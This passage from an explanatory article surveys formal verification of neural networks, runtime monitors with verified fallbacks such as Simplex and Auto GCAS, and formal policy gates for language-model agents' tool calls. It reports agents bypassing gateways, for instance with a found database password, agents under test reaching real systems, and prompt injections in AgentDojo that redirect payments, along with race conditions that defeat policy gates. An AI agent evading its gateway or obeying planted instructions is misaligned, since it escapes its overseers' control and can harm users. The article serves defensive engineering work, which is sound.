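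Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a program that generates test problems, replaces neurons whose sign is fixed with neurons whose sign can vary. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, it equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z). The network's outputs do not change, but the verifier may have to split the two new neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7 percent of the Relusplitter questions, and no other tool solved more than 35 percent.

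How hard a network is to verify also depends on the property. Power-flow networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the verifier checks whether their predictions stay within physical limits on voltages and power lines. Those checks involve sines, cosines and squares, which are harder to bound than ReLUs.

### When verifiers are wrong

As with SAT solvers, a counterexample is easy to check, but a tool that claims to have proved a property usually provides no proof to check. In the competition, a false claim of proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample, so a tool with no recorded errors may still be unsound.

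SoundnessBench was designed to expose such errors. In 2025 it contained 50 false properties, each with a hidden counterexample that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT incorrectly marked 12 of the properties as proved and CORA 18. The published scores give both tools points for those answers, but removing the points would not have changed the ranking. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, so its tool's perfect score is weaker evidence than the other tools' errors.

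In another disagreement in 2025, NNV reported that the property held in 190 of 200 questions about an image classifier, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29, so the tools must have conflicted on at least 19. NNV got the top score for this benchmark under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples, but zero under a second rule that allowed for rounding errors of one millionth. According to its developers, one of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false claims.

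SobolBox treats testing as proof. It samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. The judges marked 33 of SobolBox's answers wrong on 100 propositional formulas encoded as networks, for which the benchmark's creator knew the correct answers in advance.

Rounding causes a different kind of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different outputs. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property being verified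 on one machine but not on another.

Under the organisers' new rules for 2026, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the region, because even a small tolerance would enlarge the region and could make a true property false. If the output slightly violates the property on one machine but falls short of a violation by less than 0.0001 on the judges' machine, the tool still gets its points, but the judges don't count the result against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation. Engineers can address the problem by proving the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors.

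### Proofs from neural-network verifiers

Certificates can expose false claims of proof here just as they do for SAT solvers. For the small network, suppose some input gives y > 1.5. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, so this input must satisfy

- x₁ ≤ 1
- −x₂ ≤ 0
- x₂ − x₁ < −1.5

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 < −0.5, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the list of weights (1, 1, 1), as in the valve schedule. The other case has the same certificate with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. A checker must also confirm that the two cases cover every input.

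For a larger network, the certificate is a tree of splits with a list of weights at the end of each branch. The checker can do the additions in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't matter whether the verifier rounded numbers during its search. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues described a verifier that produces such certificates.

A tree with millions of branches needs millions of lists, which take time to write and check. The certificate also covers only the mathematical network, so it does not account for rounding on the deployed machine. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition required proofs, but both reports list them as a long-term goal. Proofs would be particularly useful for a tool like Vibecheck, since users could rely on its answers without trusting code that an AI model wrote.

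### When a network steers

All these questions concern a single run of the network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a network that must keep a car at a safe distance for a certain time. Verifying this, a task called closed-loop verification, requires a model of the car as well as the network.

The usual method is reachability analysis. It starts with the set of possible initial states and bounds the network's possible commands. It then uses the physical model to bound the states that could follow, and repeats both calculations for each time step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analyzed.

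The difficulty is that small inaccuracies build up. Suppose a cart is x metres from its target, and once a second a network moves it by

u = ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x),

which equals −x/2. The distance halves every second, so a cart that starts within 1 metre is within 1 millimetre after ten seconds.

For x between −1 and 1, interval analysis bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5. It then bounds x + u between −1.5 and 1.5, because it does not account for how the command u depends on the position x. The computed range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends almost 58 metres in each direction, although the real cart has almost stopped.

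An analysis that keeps u as a linear expression in x avoids most of this growth. On real networks such expressions are only approximate, so every step still adds some slack. If each step adds e and the system's motion multiplies existing errors by L, the total after n steps is

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With e = 1 centimetre, the bound is off by 11.6 metres after 50 steps if L = 1.1, but never by more than 10 centimetres if L = 0.9. A system that naturally damps disturbances is therefore much easier to verify over a long period. Splitting the sets gives tighter bounds, but if every step doubles their number, ten steps turn one set into 1,024.

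Engineers can also train a second network to mark out a set of safe states, then use a verifier to check that no single step can leave the set. The set is again an inductive invariant, so one check covers runs of any length without following the system through time, and errors don't build up. But the check has to cover the whole state space, which limits it to small systems. Cersyve, a VNN-COMP benchmark of this type, has two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 of its questions in 2026.

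Another benchmark applies a similar method, using a Lyapunov function, to a small drone restricted to two dimensions. To keep the problem simple, it replaces the drone's equations of motion with a network trained to imitate them. A proof then applies to a real drone only if someone has also bounded the difference between the network's imitation and the drone's actual motion.

### Requirements without an input region

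The cart's region is easy to state because its input is a distance. A self-driving car's camera takes images as input, and the car might be required to recognise every pedestrian. To verify this, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian, which nobody has. A program that could reliably decide whether an image fits that description would already be the perfect detector they are trying to build.

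Local robustness is a substitute that verifiers can handle. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a small version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in images, still detects the same object after slight changes to the pixels. Each proof covers only small pixel changes to one image. If a pedestrian in that image moves sideways by a single pixel, the values along the edges of the figure can change by far more than the 1/255 allowed, so the proof usually doesn't cover the new image. *Science of Safe AI* makes a similar criticism, noting that real disturbances to camera images include rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

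Language poses the same problem. The safeNLP benchmark concerns networks that must recognise, among other things, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Each question is reworded in several ways, the versions are converted to points in a 30-dimensional space, and the smallest box is drawn around them. The verifier checks whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a new wording of the question may fall outside the box.

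Some researchers use a second network, called a generator, to represent the camera images. In one benchmark, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs, and six of the seven tools in 2025 resolved all 60 verification queries about it. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but not other images that a real camera may record.

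## Runtime monitors with a verified fallback

A self-driving car will meet camera images that no proof about its network covers, and the network may steer badly when it does. Engineers can still prevent a crash if a simpler program checks each command and can overrule it. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Lui Sha (2001). It has three parts:

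- An unverified controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
- A verified monitor checks whether the car could still recover after carrying it out.
- If not, a verified fallback takes over while recovery is still possible.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it doesn't have to perform the network's task. A car's fallback, for example, might only brake.

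### Two cycles of a braking car

The braking condition from the car example makes a good monitor. A car at 20 m/s that measures every half second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s² or more needs a gap of 54.35 metres before it may accelerate. Here is what happens if the network demands full acceleration with 60 metres left:

| Time | Gap | Speed | Gap needed to accelerate | Result |
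|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 20 m/s | 54.35 m | The monitor permits it |
| 0.5 s | 49.75 m | 21 m/s | 59.15 m | The fallback brakes |
| 4.7 s | 5.65 m | 0 m/s | | The car has stopped |

Before permitting acceleration, the monitor must establish that the car will still be able to stop at the next check. Suppose it checks only whether the car could stop if it braked now. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, so with 45 metres left the monitor permits acceleration. By the next check, half a second later, the car is travelling at 21 m/s with 34.75 metres left, and it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The fallback brakes as hard as assumed in the model, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 9.7 m/s (35 km/h).

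### What has to be proved

The guarantee depends on four claims, besides the assumption that the car starts with room to stop:

1. **Monitor.** Whenever it permits a command, the car avoids the obstacle throughout the coming cycle and still has room to stop at the end of it.
2. **Fallback.** From every state with room to stop, the fallback does stop the car in time.
3. **Switch.** The controller's command reaches the motors only if the monitor permits it. The controller must have no other route to the motors, and it must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time. An isolation theorem like seL4's can cover the memory.
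4. **Timing.** Measuring, deciding and switching never take longer than the cycle time in the formula. If a cycle lasts 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5, a car that started to accelerate at exactly 54.35 metres hits the obstacle at about 5.4 m/s.

None of these claims depends on how the controller works. In the proof, its command is an arbitrary value, like the a := * in the car's hybrid program, and the switch can enforce the limit of 2 m/s² by capping larger commands. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. A team can therefore retrain its network every week without redoing the proof.

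The theorem covers only safety. If a network always demanded full acceleration, the car would spend its time braking, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not replace having some confidence in the controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that most runtime assurance systems check for collisions and road edges, but not whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints on its remaining budget.

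ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for this division of labour. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021. It describes how a monitor and recovery functions can bound a "complex function" that engineers cannot assure by the usual methods. Engineers then concentrate the demanding assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, though the standard does not require mathematical proof for them.

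### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either passes a command on or discards it. In the trace above, the fallback braked at 5 m/s² in the second cycle, although braking at 2.24 m/s² would have kept a safe stopping distance for another half second. A safety filter searches for such milder corrections.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a barrier certificate for a system whose command is still open. By convention its sign is reversed, so h(x) is positive or zero in the safe states. If the system moves according to x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the filter picks the u closest to the controller's request that satisfies

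∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Finding the closest u is usually a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

For the car, h is the spare distance d − v²/(2B), and the condition becomes

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

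With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter doesn't change the network's command at 80 metres, because the acceleration limit of 5 m/s² is more than the car can reach. At 60 metres the car may coast but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres at the full 5 m/s². The inequality has to hold at every instant, so a computer that recalculates it only at intervals needs an extra margin, as the monitor does.

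Finding a suitable h is difficult for a machine with limited brakes or engines. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid most of the difficulty by simulating the fallback during operation. Their program, Guardrails, does three things in each cycle:

1. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state for a fixed time.
2. It takes the smallest safety margin along that path, or the margin by which the path ends inside a small set already known to be safe, whichever is less. Call the result h.
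3. It sends the command (1 − λ) × (controller's command) + λ × (backup command), with λ = e^(−βh) for positive h and λ = 1 otherwise.

λ is close to 0 far from danger, where the system mostly follows the controller, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup takes over. If the car used this rule with β = 0.1 per metre and the network commanded 2 m/s², the car would accelerate at about 1.1 m/s² with 20 metres to spare and brake at about 2.2 m/s² with 5 metres to spare.

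Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Over five flights the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the team counted all 14 test points as successes. In the g-force test, however, the aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. The model has no overshoot, so it assumes that keeping the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g keeps the actual load in that range. It also treats the jet as a point mass and ignores wind. The team designed Guardrails to supervise AI pilots too, but a human was flying in these tests.

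### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and some of those errors may be crashes. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place a monitor called a shield between the learner and its surroundings. The shield works on a model with finitely many states, so an algorithm can work out in advance which of them are safe:

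1. Mark every crash state as unsafe.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to an unsafe state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

For example, a car drives on a track divided into cells, with a top speed of 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves that many cells. The first pass marks speed 2 with no free cells ahead, and speed 3 with none or one, because the car would crash on that step even if it braked. The second pass marks speed 3 with two free cells, because braking avoids an immediate crash but leaves the car at speed 2 with no free cells, a state already marked in the first pass. The third pass marks no new states.

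The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. At speed 2 with four free cells, the car can keep its speed but cannot speed up, because that would leave it at speed 3 with one free cell.

A shield protects the learner both during and after training, provided the model is right. However, the algorithm has to handle every state, and ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ combinations, so shields need a coarse model or a small problem. Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compared agents trained with and without runtime assurance and found that those trained with it sometimes came to depend on it, which matters if anyone later removes it.

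### Monitors generated from a proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand can get it wrong even if the proof about the model is right. ModelPlex, the method of Mitsch and Platzer that supplied the tank example, generates the monitor from the model itself. It starts from a formula stating that the model has a run leading from the measured values to the proposed ones. Proof steps in KeYmaera X then simplify this formula until only arithmetic on those values remains. For the car's controller the result is

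(d ≥ S and 0 ≤ a ≤ A) or a ≤ −B,

where S is the gap needed to accelerate. The prover checks every step, so the finished monitor cannot accept a command that the model rules out. Bohrer and colleagues (2018) extended this chain with VeriPhy, which carries such monitors down to machine code with proofs along the way.

ModelPlex can also generate a monitor for the physical part of the model. After t ≤ T seconds, this monitor checks whether the new speed is v + at and the new gap is d − vt − ½at². On a wet road that allows only 3.5 m/s², a car braking from 21 m/s is still travelling at 19.25 m/s after half a second, when the model predicts 18.5. The monitor detects the mismatch at once, but if braking began at 49.75 metres, the car now has 39.7 metres left and needs 52.9 to stop. Detecting the false assumption doesn't restore the guarantee, so the model needs a margin for bad roads from the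 start. It also has to allow for small measurement errors, or the monitor would raise an alarm in nearly every cycle.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this type since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

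Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting "two recover" over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin Israel said Auto GCAS had saved 13 or more pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The count comes from the manufacturer, and counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, though few people would dispute the 2016 case. The F-35 also has the system, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS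 For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

A recovery that the pilot didn't need can spoil an attack run or a low pass, and pilots who stop trusting the system may override it when they shouldn't. The designers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that an intervention is not a nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive", meaning that the system waits until the last moment and then pulls hard. A monitor with the largest possible margin would intervene too early to meet that standard.

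Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin appears to have published a rate of nuisance activations or a formal proof of the fielded logic. The public evidence is the service record and flight testing, including a campaign of 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Heidlauf and colleagues (2018) published a simplified F-16 model with a ground-avoidance autopilot as a challenge problem for verification tools. With 16 continuous variables and nonlinear aerodynamics, the model is much more complex than the braking car. Auto GCAS therefore supports the idea of a monitor with a fallback, but it is little evidence of whether one on a real fighter can be formally verified.

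### Trials with learned controllers

For neural networks, the evidence comes from research prototypes. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, placed a Simplex monitor over a neural network trained to steer mobile robots along a path by imitating recorded behaviour. The system stayed safe even when the team injected faults. The monitor can switch to any of several fallbacks, and it computes the states from which each can recover while the system is running. This restricts the network less than a single region fixed in advance for the worst conditions.

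Such results don't transfer automatically to other machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to two systems that use deep learning and stresses that engineers have to devise a new switching rule for each one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project with 20 formal requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris. The arm's runtime monitors caught the faults the team injected, but trials on a physical testbed exposed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

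### What a fallback costs

A monitor must allow for the worst conditions, so it restricts the controller even when conditions are good. If the car's monitor always allows for wet roads, it requires 73.25 metres before the car may accelerate at 20 m/s, even on a dry road where 54.35 metres would be enough. Jäger and colleagues note that the controller's freedom in a Simplex system depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region from which the fallback recovers. If engineers can certify only a small region, the fallback takes over in many safe situations.

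Frequent switching is itself a nuisance. In the earlier trace, the fallback kept control until the car stopped (latched switching). If the monitor instead returns control as soon as the condition holds again, the network takes over at 6 m/s with 9.25 metres left and accelerates, and the fallback brakes again half a second later. The car never hits the obstacle, but it lurches towards it. Safety filters can also chatter, switching rapidly between corrections. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one attempt to avoid needless takeovers, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information back to the complex one.

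Some machines cannot stop safely, so the monitor has no fallback unless engineers find another safe state to steer the machine to. An aeroplane can circle, but at 150 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees the circle has a radius of about 1.3 kilometres, so the monitor has to keep that much airspace clear and enough fuel in reserve. A spacecraft inspecting a satellite can fall back to an orbit around the satellite that it can follow with its engines off. Hobbs and colleagues show that in a simple model this orbit is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, so the spacecraft is safe if half the width exceeds the minimum distance.

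The last drawback is that the theorem takes d and v as given. If the camera misses a stationary lorry 45 metres ahead, the network accelerates and the monitor, which uses the same data, allows it. *Science of Safe AI* describes the general problem that a monitor has no ground truth to compare with during operation. Installing a second copy of the same software doesn't help. According to *GURU*, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that the main worry is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to build the copies differently. *Synergistic Simplex* applies this defence to perception by pairing the learned detector with a different, safety-oriented one.

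Auto GCAS doesn't depend on its pilot to locate the ground. It uses satellite positioning and a terrain database, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), so it works when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. For the same reason, it can't avoid a mast that is missing from the database, even if the pilot can see it.

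## Formal policies for the actions of AI agents

An agent built on a language model acts by sending commands to software, for example to open a power line, heat a reactor, delete a cloud server or pay an invoice. Each command is a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "refund, order 7731, $400". A monitor can compare each call with a formal policy, a set of rules that defines the permitted calls. The monitor usually refuses calls that the policy doesn't permit, but this works only if doing nothing is safe, and refusing a command to cool an overheating reactor could cause an accident.

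### The path of one request

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses the example of a shop that gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition and seasonal products. A request for that discount takes the following path:

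1. **Request.** The model proposes the call "apply bulk discount" with typed arguments: a whole number for the quantity and a list of product types.
2. **Evaluation.** The gateway adds the customer's tier, which it reads from a signed login token that the model cannot alter. It then evaluates the policy.
3. **Decision.** The gateway blocks every call by default. A call goes ahead only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it.
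4. **Execution.** The gateway forwards a permitted call to the tool. After a refusal, the model can try something else.
5. **Record.** A log keeps the request, the decision and the result for auditors.

The gateway also hides tools that the policy would never let the agent use, so the model doesn't waste attempts on them.

A policy enforced at a gateway has no effect on calls that bypass the gateway. For example, an agent that finds a database password can connect to the database directly. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments, so a system that relies on a gateway also needs evidence that agents can't bypass it.

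### Cedar and its Lean model

AWS writes these policies in Cedar, an open-source language it developed for access rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team modelled the language in Lean and proved properties of the model, including that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, that the order of the rules never affects the decision, and that evaluation always terminates.

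The hardest proof concerned the validator, which checks policies before use. It showed that evaluating a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. This matters because Cedar ignores any rule that fails with an error. If someone misspells "owner" as "pwner" in a forbid rule, the rule forbids nothing, and Cedar may allow a request that the rule was meant to stop. Running the validator catches this mistake before the policy is used.

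The Lean model has 1,673 lines, while the production code, written in Rust, has 15,693. No proof connects the two, so the team generates millions of random inputs every day and checks that both versions give the same answer. The team found 4 bugs in the validator while working on the proofs, and 21 more in various components through random testing. This approach gives weaker assurance than CompCert's proof, which covers the compiler itself, but it let the team write ordinary, fast Rust. The median decision in these tests took 10 microseconds.

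### Asking a solver about every request

Cedar has no loops, and its designers kept it simple enough for a sound and complete translation into logic, according to *Cedar* (2024). Engineers can therefore ask an SMT solver, before any agent runs, whether some request r satisfies

policy permits r, and r breaks the rule.

If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no permitted request breaks the rule.

The same technique compares two versions of a policy. Let q be the quantity ordered, and let L mean that the order contains a limited-edition product. In a second example from AWS, the original policy permits a discount if

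q ≥ 50 and not L.

An administrator changes this to

q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200).

The new policy is strictly more permissive than the old one, although its extra condition makes it look stricter. The solver establishes this by searching for requests that only one of the policies permits. A request that only the new policy permits must satisfy q ≥ 50, L and q ≤ 200, and an order of 73 limited-edition items does. The solver finds no request that only the old policy permits, because L would have to be both true and false.

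AWS runs similar checks when an administrator writes policies or attaches them to a gateway. The checks detect rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, and permit rules that a forbid rule always overrides.

### Two lines to a hospital

Suppose a hospital gets its electricity through lines A and B, and an agent can open either line for maintenance. An open line carries no current. The policy has two rules:

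- Permit "open A" if B is closed.
- Permit "open B" if A is closed.

At least one of lines A and B must stay closed. To check this requirement, an engineer uses the solver to search for a state with at least one line closed and a permitted request that would leave both open. Opening A would leave both open only if B were already open, and the policy blocks the request in that case. The same is true for B, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The requirement is therefore an inductive invariant, and every sequence of single requests is safe.

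Now suppose two agents send requests at almost the same moment:

| Time | Request to open A | Request to open B | State of the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Arrives | Arrives | Both closed |
| 1 ms | The gate reads "B closed" and permits it | The gate reads "A closed" and permits it | Both closed |
| 50 ms | A opens | B opens | Both open |

The hospital loses power even though each decision was correct for the snapshot the gate used. The proof treated checking and switching as one step, but the real system performed them separately. A single agent that sends several calls in parallel can cause the same failure.

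Making the two steps indivisible fixes this. The gate locks the state of both lines, reads it, decides, opens the line, waits for confirmation and only then releases the lock. The second request has to wait, and the gate refuses it because A is already open. Requests now take effect one at a time, as the proof assumed.

The lock must cover everything the rule reads. If each request locked only the line it was about to open, the two requests would not conflict and both lines would still open. Engineers have to build the lock into the surrounding system, because Cedar only evaluates the data it receives and stores nothing between requests. The lock also doesn't protect against a storm that brings down B while A is open for maintenance, since the model includes only lines that agents switch.

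### A lock for laboratory robots

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for laboratories in which an AI model plans experiments and robots carry them out. The system logs the request, locks the equipment, simulates the operation, tests the result against safety limits, executes it and confirms the outcome. A failure at any stage aborts the operation. The limits come from the laboratory's operational design domain, which uses inequalities on quantities such as temperature and pressure to define the conditions under which the laboratory is meant to operate. During execution, control barrier functions adjust commands that would cross a limit.

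In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, the planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command. The planner instead proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this version passes.

A lock keeps other commands away from the equipment, but a reaction can keep heating up while the simulation runs, which would make the simulation's result out of date. The design therefore also needs a limit on how much can change before execution. *Safe-SDL* gives no measured rates of violations or interceptions and leaves deployment results to a later version, so it is best read as a proposal.

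### Rules about earlier calls

Many business rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, an airline may require its agent to check, before cancelling a booking, that none of the flights on it have been flown. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy is a pattern over sequences of calls, and the gate permits a call only if the sequence so far still fits the pattern. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which also tracks the earlier data an action depends on, even when the data passed through another agent.

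A gate can refuse a call but can't make the agent issue one, so it can't enforce a liveness rule such as "after writing a file, read it back". *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model first write a plan as a small program with branches. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. A monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan provides another way to continue.

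He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under a written policy, and Toolathlon contains long jobs with files and documents. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria or any violation | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with |
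|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Toolathlon (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations with any model, largely because its monitor blocks calls that break the same formal rules used to count violations. If a rule misstated the airline's policy, the count would not reveal the error. Plan verification alone had little effect on violations. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, it reduced them from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero.

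Task completion is better evidence because it depends on whether the agent achieved the intended outcome. The gains in customer service are large, and the best rival method completed only 56 percent of the airline tasks without a violation. On Toolathlon, however, Opus completed 8 tasks with enforcement and 13 without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer with enforcement, while the other two models did about as well as before.

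### A gate with no model inside

NOMOS, from the company Corners, turns a written policy into a gate that makes each decision in microseconds without calling a language model. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested it on τ²-bench with an agent that runs on a 26-billion-parameter open model. Among calls that changed a booking or an order, the share that violated the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. The airline agent's initial rate is 36.8 percent, rather than 66.3, if one reads the policy as letting a single customer confirmation cover a batch of changes.

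For comparison, the team rebuilt a gate that uses a language model to judge every such call. The gate made the simulated conversations take 74 percent longer.

They also tested payments with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in 46.5 percent of the banking runs. Progent, a rival system that generates a new policy for each user request, reduced this to 5.6 percent, and NOMOS reduced it to zero.

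The difference arose mainly in tasks such as "pay the bill in this file". The request does not specify an account, so Progent's policy could not restrict the recipient, and payments to the attacker's account sometimes got through. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. This stops the attack, but it also blocks payment of the genuine bill, whose account number appears only in the file. Without an attack, the agent completed 79.2 percent of tasks with no defence, 70.8 percent with NOMOS and 62.5 percent with Progent. With only 16 tasks, the gap between the two defences is not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues were also testing their own product, and they note that Progent's developers report that attackers succeeded only 1.0 percent of the time with generated policies.

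### Translating prose into rules

The written policy must be translated into logic, and a language model often writes the first draft. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37 percent of the candidate rules that their model extracted for the airline and 13 percent of those for the retailer. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Simple checks against the list of tools and their arguments caught such defects without a solver.

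Those checks don't catch every bad rule. During development, one well-formed rule refused 95.9 percent of the calls to which it applied in conversations where the agent had completed the task correctly. The team found it by replaying recorded conversations through the gate.

A rule that is too permissive can go unnoticed, while one that is too strict soon draws complaints. For example, the policy "patients may view their own records" might become "patients may view records". In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), model-written rules omitted such ownership conditions in 60 percent of cases and conditions on status, such as "pending", in 44 percent. Checking the original text for these qualifiers reduced both figures to zero on the same dataset. The check covers only those two kinds of condition, so it would miss an omitted spending limit.

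In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have one model translate policy documents into Cedar while another criticises the result. On a medical benchmark, their policies cover much more of the source text than earlier hand-written rules. Wider coverage doesn't show that each rule is right, so people still have to compare the rules with the text. He et al. spent a few hours per benchmark on this comparison, but later found misstated and missing rules while auditing their results. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a policy can be deterministic without being correct or complete.

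### Checking what a model says

AWS also applies solvers to text. Its Automated Reasoning checks are meant for questions such as whether an employee qualifies for a benefit. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a language model first converts the company's rules into logic. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the answer into logic too, and the service tests whether it follows from the rules or contradicts them. The service reports its finding but does not block the answer, so the application has to handle the result. The check also adds a delay that grows with the number of variables in the policy.

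AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) states that the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, a best-case figure that AWS repeats in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The supporting research, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), describes the system and its benchmarks and also comes from Amazon. No independent test of the accuracy figure appears to have been published.

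Bayless and colleagues report "soundness" above 99 percent. Strict soundness is all or nothing, so a percentage makes sense only because the result covers the translation as well as the solver. To reduce translation errors, the system translates each text several times and checks whether the versions are logically equivalent. This exposes inconsistent readings but misses mistakes that all the versions share.

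### What a policy cannot see

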